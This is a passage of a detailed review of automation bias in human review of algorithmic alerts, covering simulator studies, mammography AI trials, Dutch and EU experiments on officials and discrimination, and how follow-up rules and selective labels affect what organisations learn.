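# Automation bias in human review of algorithmic alerts, and the effect of mandatory follow-up

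## How people defer to alerts, and what a follow-up rule changes

Many public bodies and companies use software that produces alerts about people who may need attention, such as a benefit claimant whose income may have changed, a family whose children may be at risk, a traveller whose details resemble an entry in a database, or a pupil who may be carrying a weapon. A member of staff usually checks the alert, and a rule determines what must happen next. These organisations rely on the reviewer to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have studied whether reviewers do so for more than thirty years, and the results depend a good deal on the task and the rule.

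Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated signal over other evidence, or to look less carefully because the signal exists. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert, as when a caseworker stops a flagged payment even though the payslips on file show that the claim is correct. An omission error is overlooking a problem, even an obvious one, because no alert came. A related problem, complacency, is paying less attention while supervising a system that usually works.

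Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, which they think resembles complacency, people don't consult contrary evidence that is easy to reach. In the strong form, people see the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Both forms require contrary evidence to be available, so on this account a reviewer who accepts a false flag when nothing on file contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. This excludes many cases in practice, because a thin file may contain nothing that could expose a false flag.

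People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they discount an algorithm's advice even though it is right, often after seeing it fail. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both tendencies in one task. The general public followed wrong advice from a decision aid in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, did so in 3.9%. However, the cadets were no more willing than the public to follow correct advice. Resisting bad advice and accepting good advice appear to be separate skills, and training may improve one without affecting the other.

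### The simulated flights

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, evidently describes the same study in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, while also pressing the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge went into the red. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid was not always accurate.

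The aid was right on 88 events. On six it stayed silent, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, or 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18, or 3%. On another six events the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (The report's discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on the silent events at 65%, but its own count of misses gives 59%.)

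Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving overall performance once it failed on roughly one event in five.

Trained pilots also deferred to alerts. *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes a related simulation in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire to look for. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a warning was not enough on its own.

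Recent studies mostly report lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also cites field studies in which people frequently overrode such advice.

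The figures differ partly because Skitka's 65% is a share of wrong prompts, whereas the pathology figure is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. The order of work may also matter. The pathology experts formed a view before they saw the AI's estimate, while the students saw the prompt first and had to look for a reason to doubt it. A reviewer who opens a case because software flagged it is closer to the students' position.

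### Why people defer

The simplest explanation for why people defer to alerts is that accepting an alert takes less effort than checking it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with 2,784 online workers, who judged whether an AI had read the right greenhouse gas figure from a table in a company report. The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves and included deliberate errors. Half the participants had to supply the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion wrong, and the other half only had to mark it.

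The extra step led participants to make fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also changed fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, against 66% in the group without the step, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and how long they took. The kind of error mattered far more than the extra step. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules of the task.

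Trust may also lead people to stop checking a system once they have learned or heard that it is usually right. The evidence is mixed. Skitka's students followed their aid into error even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Still, those who thought it gave bad directions more often made fewer commission errors. Beck and colleagues found that participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, but that it made no clear difference whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Participants' general attitude to AI seems to have mattered more than their brief experience with this system.

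Shared responsibility may also contribute. People tend to put in less effort when others share a task, and some may treat the machine as another person sharing the work. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was strong (0.66). But that figure comes from only 39 people, who answered after the flights, when some may have been trying to explain their mistakes to themselves.

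Workload also limits review, since a reviewer with two minutes per case cannot read a long file. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made under an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias, because the fault lies in how the system is used when operators have no time to verify anything. They also cite a review that found the bias in people with only one task, so a heavy workload is not necessary for it. In the pathology experiment, the rate of wrongly abandoned judgements stayed at about 7% under time pressure, though the pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

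These explanations suggest different remedies: less work per correction, better information about error rates, a named person accountable for the decision, or more staff. An organisation that picks the wrong one may see no change.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), surveys the evidence, with guidance from over 100 experts. It treats both kinds of error as demonstrated for older automation in settings such as aviation. For AI, it reports evidence of the bias in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. Wrong AI ratings, for example, have made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Bengio and colleagues cite the experiment by Beck and colleagues as a sign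 that people are less likely to make corrections when doing so takes effort, but they don't mention that accuracy held up.

### A worked example

Suppose software screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the problem it looks for, a base rate of 1%. The software flags 90 of those 100. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 people, which adds 495 false positives. Of the 585 flags, 90 are correct, a hit rate of about 15%.

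In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases that the software catches and *f* the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags, then

hit rate = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The share of alerts that are correct depends mostly on how common the problem is among the people screened. If 10% of them had it, 67% of the same software's alerts would be correct.

What happens to the 585 depends on who does what with the flags. The fractions in the table are averages.

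| Treatment of the flags | People followed up | Have the problem | Do not have it | True cases dropped | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff follow up every flag | 585 | 90 | 495 | 0 | 15% |
| A reviewer clears 70% of false flags and, by mistake, 5% of true ones | 234 | 85.5 | 148.5 | 4.5 | 37% |
| The same reviewer does this for half the flags and passes the rest | 409.5 | 87.75 | 321.75 | 2.25 | 21% |
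| A reviewer passes everything | 585 | 90 | 495 | 0 | 15% |

The careful reviewer spares about 347 people an unnecessary follow-up but misses 4.5 true cases, which is about 77 people spared for each case missed. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the follow-up is a letter asking for payslips or a police visit, and whether a missed case means an undetected overpayment or an injured child. A reviewer who passes every alert on for follow-up produces the same outcome as a rule that requires follow-up without review, except that the reviewer must be paid and each file carries a reassuring signature.

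How often a reviewer disagrees with the software is a poor measure of the reviewer's value. The hit rate rises when the reviewer keeps a larger share of true flags than of false ones, here 95% against 30%. A reviewer who overruled the software on half the flags, chosen at random, would drop 45 true cases and leave the hit rate at 15%.

The example also shows that alerts can be much less reliable than the aid in Skitka's simulator. The students' aid was right 94% of the times it gave a prompt, whereas 85% of the flags here are wrong. Reviewers who learned how their cases turned out would have good reason to grow sceptical of the flags, perhaps even averse to them, but many reviewers never find out.

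### Three kinds of rule

In everyday use, "follow-up" covers several duties. Under mandatory review, a person must check each flag before anyone acts on it, and may dismiss it. Under mandatory follow-up, each flag must lead to a set action, such as an investigation, a case review or a police visit. Under a default with override, each flag leads to action unless a person overrides it, often with a supervisor's approval.

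Mandatory review, the form that some European duties of human oversight take, relies on the reviewer's judgement more than the other two do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this placing a human "in the loop", rather than "on the loop" (watching and stepping in on exceptions) or "over the loop" (setting objectives and reviewing overall performance). Under the book's conditions for real oversight, reviewers need to know that they may override the system, and doing so must not harm their careers when managers count cases per hour. They also need training on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and information about its confidence and limits when they decide.

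Telling people to check seems to achieve little without such conditions. In another experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's directions, told a second that they must, and told a third that they must while also explaining automation bias. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every direction, and some worked in pairs. Neither the word nor working in pairs made a detectable difference. Students told they must verify followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong directions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Those who also had the bias explained to them followed 2.59, but the explanation had no effect on omission errors.

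A check can mislead people even when they carry it out. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants researched an AI's answers online, knowing that it was mostly but not always correct. They became more confident in its answers afterwards, including the wrong ones. The paper also summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone where the people were better than the AI to begin with. This suggests that mandatory review is unlikely to help unless reviewers know something the software does not.

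Mandatory follow-up removes the reviewer's decision about whether to act, so it makes no difference at that point whether the reviewer is deferential or careful. All 495 people in the example get the letter or the visit. Whoever carries out the follow-up then has to judge the case. That person gathers evidence the software never had, which should help, but usually knows about the flag and may still be inclined to read the evidence as confirming it.

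A default with override keeps the reviewer's discretion but makes disagreeing more work. A caseworker who agrees with the flag does nothing, while one who disagrees writes a reason and perhaps waits for a manager. The experiment by Beck and colleagues is the closest laboratory match, though typing in a number is a far milder burden than arguing with a supervisor. If their result carries over, a default should make overrides rarer whether the flag is right or wrong, so reviewers would clear fewer false flags and drop fewer true cases.

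In the example, the software never flagged ten people who have the problem, and none of the three rules covers them. A rule could even leave them worse off if working through 585 flags takes up time when staff might otherwise have noticed them.

### What nobody learns about the cases left alone

An organisation that follows up only some of its flags cannot fully judge how good its software is. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from lending. A lender sees whether an applicant repays only if the loan officer approves the loan. If the officer refuses someone the software would have approved, there is no repayment record to show which decision was right.

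Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them. Child protection has the same problem. As *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes, maltreatment hotline staff learn the outcome only when a worker screens a report in, meaning sends it for investigation.

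The loss of information can be large. The careful reviewer sends on 234 flags and clears 351, and the organisation sees 85.5 confirmed cases. The software's hit rate could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the 351 cleared people had the problem, to 75%, if all of them did. The follow-up records cannot narrow that range. They also cannot show whether the reviewer judges flags well, because the 4.5 true cases the reviewer wrongly cleared look the same as the false flags they correctly cleared. A manager who looks only at completed follow-ups will see a hit rate of 37% and may attribute it to the software.

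The gap carries over into the next version of the software if developers train it on the same records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model learns how likely a problem is given the file and given that a person already thought the case worth acting on, P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), rather than how likely it is given the file alone, P(Y = 1 | X). If screeners habitually close a certain kind of report, the training records don't show how those reports would have turned out.

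Mandatory follow-up does better in this one respect. It burdens the most people, but it also gives an organisation the clearest view of that burden, because pursuing all 585 flags shows that 495 were false. The organisation still learns nothing about the 9,415 people without a flag. Random checks could fill both gaps, but they are slow and laborious when the problem is rare. Checking 100 of the 351 flags the reviewer cleared would find about one true case, and finding one among the unflagged people would take about 1,000 checks.

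Researchers can also run a randomised trial. D'Amour, discussing methods that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed, explains that if chance decides which cases get AI assistance, researchers can measure how much better or worse the assisted decisions are, despite the missing outcomes. They can only put bounds on how well the software would do alone, and those bounds widen with the number of cases that the software would have pursued and people did not. The method also assumes that the outcome depends on the decision and not on how anyone reached it. Follow-up of flagged people can easily break that assumption, because an investigator who knows that a family has a high score may search harder and so find more.

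## Radiologists given wrong AI ratings of mammograms

Reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to look for breast cancer, is a good test of whether expertise protects a reviewer from bad advice. Radiologists train for years, all the evidence is on the screen, and a biopsy or a few years of follow-up usually shows which rating was correct.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of a purported AI system. The researchers controlled which of its ratings were wrong. Its first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

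The ratings used BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Category 1 means there is nothing to report and category 2 means a finding is benign, so in both cases the woman returns to routine screening. Category 3 means probably benign and usually leads to another scan within months. Category 4 means suspicious and category 5 highly suggestive of cancer, and both normally lead to a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a tissue sample. The rating largely determines what happens next, although it is not a diagnosis, so a wrong rating can lead to a needless biopsy or return a woman with cancer to routine screening.

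| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still got fewer than half of the 12 misleading cases right. The inexperienced group got between two and three right.

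The three groups' performance differed noticeably only when the AI's rating was wrong. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI rated correctly would therefore learn little about who could catch its mistakes. Inexperienced radiologists were also especially likely to follow ratings that were too high, an error that leads to unnecessary tests.

### How far to trust the result

The experiment compares radiologists' performance with right and wrong AI advice but doesn't measure it without advice, so it can't show how much of the 60-point drop in the inexperienced group came from being misled and how much came from cases they would have got wrong anyway.

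Matching the exact category is also hard. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten trainee radiologists rate 223 breasts without help. The trainees matched the experts' category in 46.6% of readings and came within one category in 88.6%. Some of the wrong ratings in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues may also have been off by only one category.

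The simulated AI was wrong in 30% of the main cases. If it had been wrong in 5%, and the radiologists had behaved in the same way, the inexperienced group would have got about 77% right overall and the very experienced group about 80%. But the radiologists might have deferred more to each error from a more reliable tool, because they would have had fewer chances to become suspicious. The ten opening cases, in which the AI made no errors, also encouraged trust. No patient's care depended on the answers, which may have made it easier to accept a rating without checking it.

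*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, classes findings from simulated reading experiments as a "signal", a grade below findings from randomised trials with a suitable comparison. That seems fair, because the experiment is good evidence that experienced specialists can defer to wrong advice but doesn't reliably show how often they do so at work.

A second reader experiment, which tracked readers' eyes, supports the same conclusion. The radiology news site AuntMinnie describes it in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the AI wrongly gave the all-clear, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%, and readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This fits the weak form of automation bias, in which people fail to look.

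### Counting what advice gains and loses

A real AI tool also gives correct advice, so an overall evaluation has to weigh the mistakes it leads radiologists to make against those it helps them avoid.

The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* allows such a count. Its 28 experts judged the tumour-cell share in 20 images alone, and again two weeks later with a working AI. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for direct DNA sequencing. Against the 38 right answers that the experts gave up for wrong ones stand 29 wrong answers that the AI led them to put right, out of 560 assessments:

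net effect = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / all assessments = (29 − 38) / 560 ≈ −1.6%.

By this count the advice did slight harm, but the experts' estimates became more accurate on average. Their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. The results differ because the count only includes changes that cross the 25% line. If the true figure is 40%, an expert who moves from 60% to 45% has improved a good deal without affecting the count. If it is 26%, an expert who moves from 27% to 24% adds an error. Which measure matters depends on how the doctor will use the estimate.

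The trainees studied by Cîrlig and colleagues did somewhat better. After seeing the output of a commercial AI, they moved 131 ratings closer to the experts' category and 80 further away, a net gain of 51 in 2,230 readings, or 2.3%. However, they could also see their own first ratings, and no group did a second reading without AI, so some of the gain may come from looking twice. Confidence changed more than accuracy, rising in 372 readings and falling in 57. Where only confidence changed, the trainees mostly attributed this to trusting the AI over their own first judgement.

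A little algebra shows when advice should help. Suppose a reader is right in a share *a* of cases and the software in a share *r*. When only one of them is right, the reader switches to the software's answer with probability *g*, whichever of them it is. The reader then gains *g* times the share of cases where only the software is right, and loses *g* times the share where only the reader is right. Cases where both are right cancel out, so the difference between those two shares is *r* − *a*, and

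net effect = *g*(*r* − *a*).

A radiologist who cannot tell good advice from bad therefore benefits from the software only if it is more accurate than the radiologist. Deferring to it more makes the gain or loss larger. Radiologists do better than the formula predicts if they can tell which advice is good.

In an experiment by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), described in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. They first read them without AI and then, after six weeks, with a commercial AI system. In both rounds they discussed suspicious cases before making a final decision.

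| | Radiologists alone | AI alone | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer correctly picked out (of 379) | 307 | 261 | 284 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (of 379) | 255 | 364 | 326 |

The AI was worse than the radiologists at detecting cancers but better at clearing healthy women. When the radiologists used the AI, their results moved exactly halfway to the AI's on cancers and about two-thirds of the way on healthy women. They missed 39 cancers they had found alone and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23, but cleared 71 more healthy women.

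Most of this came from the radiologists dropping their own suspicions. In their individual readings, they changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear and only six the other way. In 57 of the 168, the woman had cancer. They most often dropped suspicions about findings they had rated as only mildly suspicious. They worked faster, at 13 seconds per examination instead of 21.

The gain on healthy women probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary screening. When radiologists first read these mammograms in the Swedish screening programme, where cancer is rare, they cleared 98% of the healthy women without AI. The three radiologists in the experiment seem to have noticed that their set contained many cancers and become more suspicious, which produced many false alarms that the AI could help remove.

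### What happens to flags in real screening

In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If either finds something suspicious, doctors usually hold a consensus discussion and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. British programmes call a similar step arbitration. An AI flag can enter this process as if it came from another reader. Doctors must then review the flag, and the woman hears nothing unless they decide to recall her.

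ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women, used AI as a third reader. The radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, and a flag from the AI alone was enough to send a case to consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that doctors recalled 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone. But among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

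Every 1,000 flags from the AI alone led to about 46 recalls and ten detected cancers, while every 1,000 from a single radiologist led to about 142 recalls and five detected cancers. Recalls from the AI's flags were still more likely to reveal cancer when the researchers counted only invasive cancers (13% against about 3%), according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

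Two German studies allow a comparison. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) followed 15,356 women under a similar arrangement. The AI added 861 cases to the consensus discussions, and these led to 149 more recalls and the detection of ten more cancers.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a much larger study that used AI differently. When a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%), leading to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

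| Study | Flags that led to recall | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD (AI-only flags) | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| German third-reader study (AI-only flags) | 17% | 7% | 1.2 |
| PRAIM (alerts after a clear reading) | 24% | 38% | 9.1 |

The first two studies found nearly the same number of cancers per flag, but the German doctors recalled almost four times as many women to find them. This shows that the share of recalled women who had cancer depends heavily on how strict the doctors were about whom to recall. The software and the populations differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra recalls were wasted.

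PRAIM's alerts were much more productive, mainly because the software issued them only for the most suspicious images. Some of the 204 cancers might have been found anyway, since the other radiologist could have flagged the same examination.

### Too much trust or too little

The Swedish figures suggest that doctors trusted the AI's flags too little. Recalls prompted by the AI proved right more than six times as often as recalls prompted by a colleague. If doctors had held both to the same standard, one might expect the two rates to be about equal, so they seem to have wanted much stronger evidence before acting on a flag from the AI.

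This inference is uncertain because hit rates are averages. The AI-only flags may have included a few obvious cancers among hundreds of unconvincing flags, in which case doctors applying a single standard would produce the same pattern. The German third-reader study is also evidence against the inference. About 7% of its extra recalls found cancer, compared with 15% of recalls from ordinary double reading.

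The number of cancers among the dismissed flags would settle the matter. The ScreenTrustCAD researchers planned to look for these once enough time had passed. A British study already offers an answer for another system. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the past mammograms of 50,000 women, replaced the second reader with Google's AI, and asked 22 readers to arbitrate. They used records covering more than three years to identify which women were later diagnosed with cancer.

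The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false positives (74%). They also overruled its flags for 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Of those cancers, 13 were found at the original screening, 28 before the next screening and 52 at the next screening.

The published rates also show how well arbitrators separated true flags from false ones, counting flags from the AI and the first human reader together. They did well on cancers that doctors had found at the original screening, dismissing about 7% of those flags, compared with about 73% of the flags on healthy women. But they also dismissed about 75% of the flags on women whose cancer emerged later, so for that group, review by two specialists was no better than dismissing flags at random. Arbitration almost eliminated the AI's potential to find cancers earlier, which was its main advantage over a second human reader.

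Distrust alone does not explain why the arbitrators overruled the AI. In 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to reject the evidence they saw, even though the woman did have cancer. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer. The arbitrators could often consult earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, and an unchanged spot may have reassured them. Still, trust was modest, with 15 of the 21 who answered a survey saying they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options.

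Radiologists may trust the software more when it finds nothing. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those without a tag. Easy images take less time anyway, so the difference doesn't prove that radiologists were careless. They still sent 8,032 of the examinations tagged normal to consensus review and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer.

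The best test of whether low AI scores falsely reassure radiologists comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists looked at the image first without the software's marks and then with them. If low scores had made the single readers careless, no second reader would have caught their mistakes, and more women should have been diagnosed with cancer between screenings.

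*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found 1.55 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 with ordinary double reading. The difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups. If radiologists had often deferred to the AI's false flags, that last figure would have been lower in the AI group.

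According to Sánchez's summary of the MASAI trial, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44%. In an earlier analysis of about 80,000 women, they recalled 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of women in each group had false positives. The trial did not separately report how many flags came only from the AI or how often radiologists dismissed them, so its results show that the arrangement worked as a whole, but not how well radiologists judged individual flags.

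The screening studies' results differ greatly from those of the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and the order of work probably explains part of the difference. In all the screening studies except the British one, radiologists formed a view before seeing the AI's marks or alerts. In ScreenTrustCAD, a group of doctors also decided whether to act on a flag, and they had reason to be wary because most of the cases flagged only by the AI were false alarms.

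### What each mistake costs

Recall can involve ultrasound, further X-rays or an MRI scan, and Eisemann and colleagues note that it causes anxiety and uncertainty. Radiologists in their study recalled 19,330 women, of whom 2,881 had cancer. So about 16,400 women without cancer went through at least some of this, and doctors recommended a biopsy for roughly 1,900 of them, or about one in eight or nine.

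Finding more cancers can do harm if some would never have caused trouble, because women are then treated unnecessarily. Conti and colleagues raise this concern about MASAI, where the earlier analysis counted 60 very early, non-invasive cancers with AI and 38 without. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more optimistic because most of the additional cancers were small but invasive. The trial did not measure deaths or overtreatment, so it cannot resolve this disagreement.

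When doctors dismiss a correct AI flag, the woman gets a letter saying that all is well. Her cancer then grows until she notices a symptom or attends her next screening, which in Britain is three years later. Gommers and colleagues say in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that earlier detection might allow less aggressive treatment and improve her prognosis.

Such dismissals happened before AI too. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports that, in a Swiss programme, radiologists had noticed and discussed an abnormality at the previous screening in 26.1% of the women who later developed an interval cancer. They investigated about half of these women further and found no cancer. They sent home the other half, about one in eight of all the women with interval cancers, without further tests.

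## Officials given wrong or discriminatory algorithmic advice

Officials who judge people rarely learn whether they were right, whereas a biopsy or later screening usually shows whether a mammogram was read correctly. If a teacher is dismissed, for example, nobody can find out how well they would have taught. Officials' prejudices can also affect which advice they accept. Experiments with officials therefore need to test both whether they follow the software and whether they follow it more readily against some groups than others.

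### The Dutch experiments

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in total. Their article, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), is the main evidence against the idea that officials generally defer to algorithms.

*Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants imagined sitting on a school board and deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They were given a human resources officer's written evaluation and a number predicting how well the teacher would perform. The number conflicted with the other evidence. The researchers told one group that an algorithm had produced the number and the other group that a human expert had.

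| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the human expert? | Followed a low score more when the teacher had a Moroccan name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 members of the public | No clear difference | Not tested |
| 2 | 904 members of the public | No clear difference | Yes |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | No, they followed it less | No |

These results show that, in this task, calling the adviser an algorithm did not make participants more likely to follow the advice. They don't show that participants resisted bad advice, because everyone in the Dutch experiments received advice, whereas Skitka compared students who had an aid with students who had none. If 60% of the Dutch participants had followed a misleading number whoever produced it, the experiments would still have found no automation bias.

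Studies 1 and 2 could also have missed a small effect. With about 300 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is up to eight percentage points in study 1 and six or seven in study 2.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following an algorithm's advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. Study 2 tested for this by changing one teacher's name between two groups of participants. All three teachers had traditionally Dutch names in one group, while in the other the teacher with the lowest predicted performance had a traditionally Moroccan name. Participants were significantly more likely to act on the low prediction when the teacher's name was Moroccan, and it made no clear difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human.

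A simpler explanation is that some participants would have treated the Moroccan teacher more harshly even without a prediction. Everyone saw a prediction, so the comparison can't fully separate participants whose prejudice made them accept the advice from those who would have made the same decision without it. The teacher loses the contract in both cases, but withholding the score would help only in the first.

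The civil servants in study 3 did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the childcare benefits scandal, which had received wide coverage in the Netherlands shortly before the study. The Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm to flag benefit applicants as high-risk for further scrutiny, and nationality was one of its criteria. The researchers think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination and less willing to trust algorithms, which would explain why the participants preferred the human expert.

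The scandal is a plausible explanation for the difference, but study 3 differed from the earlier studies in two ways: it took place after the scandal, and its participants were civil servants. Civil servants may always have been warier of algorithms, or better at noticing that a question was about ethnicity. Because no civil servants were tested before the scandal, nobody can say how much of the difference it caused, or how long its effect lasted.

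Some evidence of selective adherence comes from real decisions. Kazim and Tomlinson cite research by Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score with a recommendation that they could override. Judges were more likely to impose harsher conditions than recommended on moderate-risk black defendants than on similar white defendants. Part of the overall gap arose because judges in counties with more white residents were more receptive to the new system, but individual judges also treated similar black and white defendants differently.

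### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether human oversight stops discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Unlike the Dutch studies, the experiment included a group that received no advice.

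The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, then received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used these results to train software that predicted who would perform well or repay most. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The generic version strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

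The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the 1,411 participants, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each participant's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

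No follow-up rule applied here or in the Dutch studies. The closest of the three kinds of rule is mandatory review, because participants were free to reject the advice.

Professionals made little use of the AI. When it graded one applicant two steps above the other, the strongest recommendation in the analysis, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. People who followed the AI in one decision out of ten and chose at random in the rest would be expected to produce the same result.

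The averages in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer report on the experiment, show that ignoring it was costly.

| Task | Advice | Average result of the choices made | Result of always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending (points repaid) | None | 109.1 | |
| | Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| | Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
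| Hiring (correct sums) | None | 59.1 | |
| | Fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| | Generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Professionals without AI did no better than chance, and those with AI did no better than those without. The AI's advantage is probably overstated, because the applicants came from the 528 people whose results had trained it, and the researchers did not test it on a separate group. The task was also artificial, since a bank employee has little reason to know how a stranger's age and income relate to repayments in a game.

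### Weak influence in a bad direction

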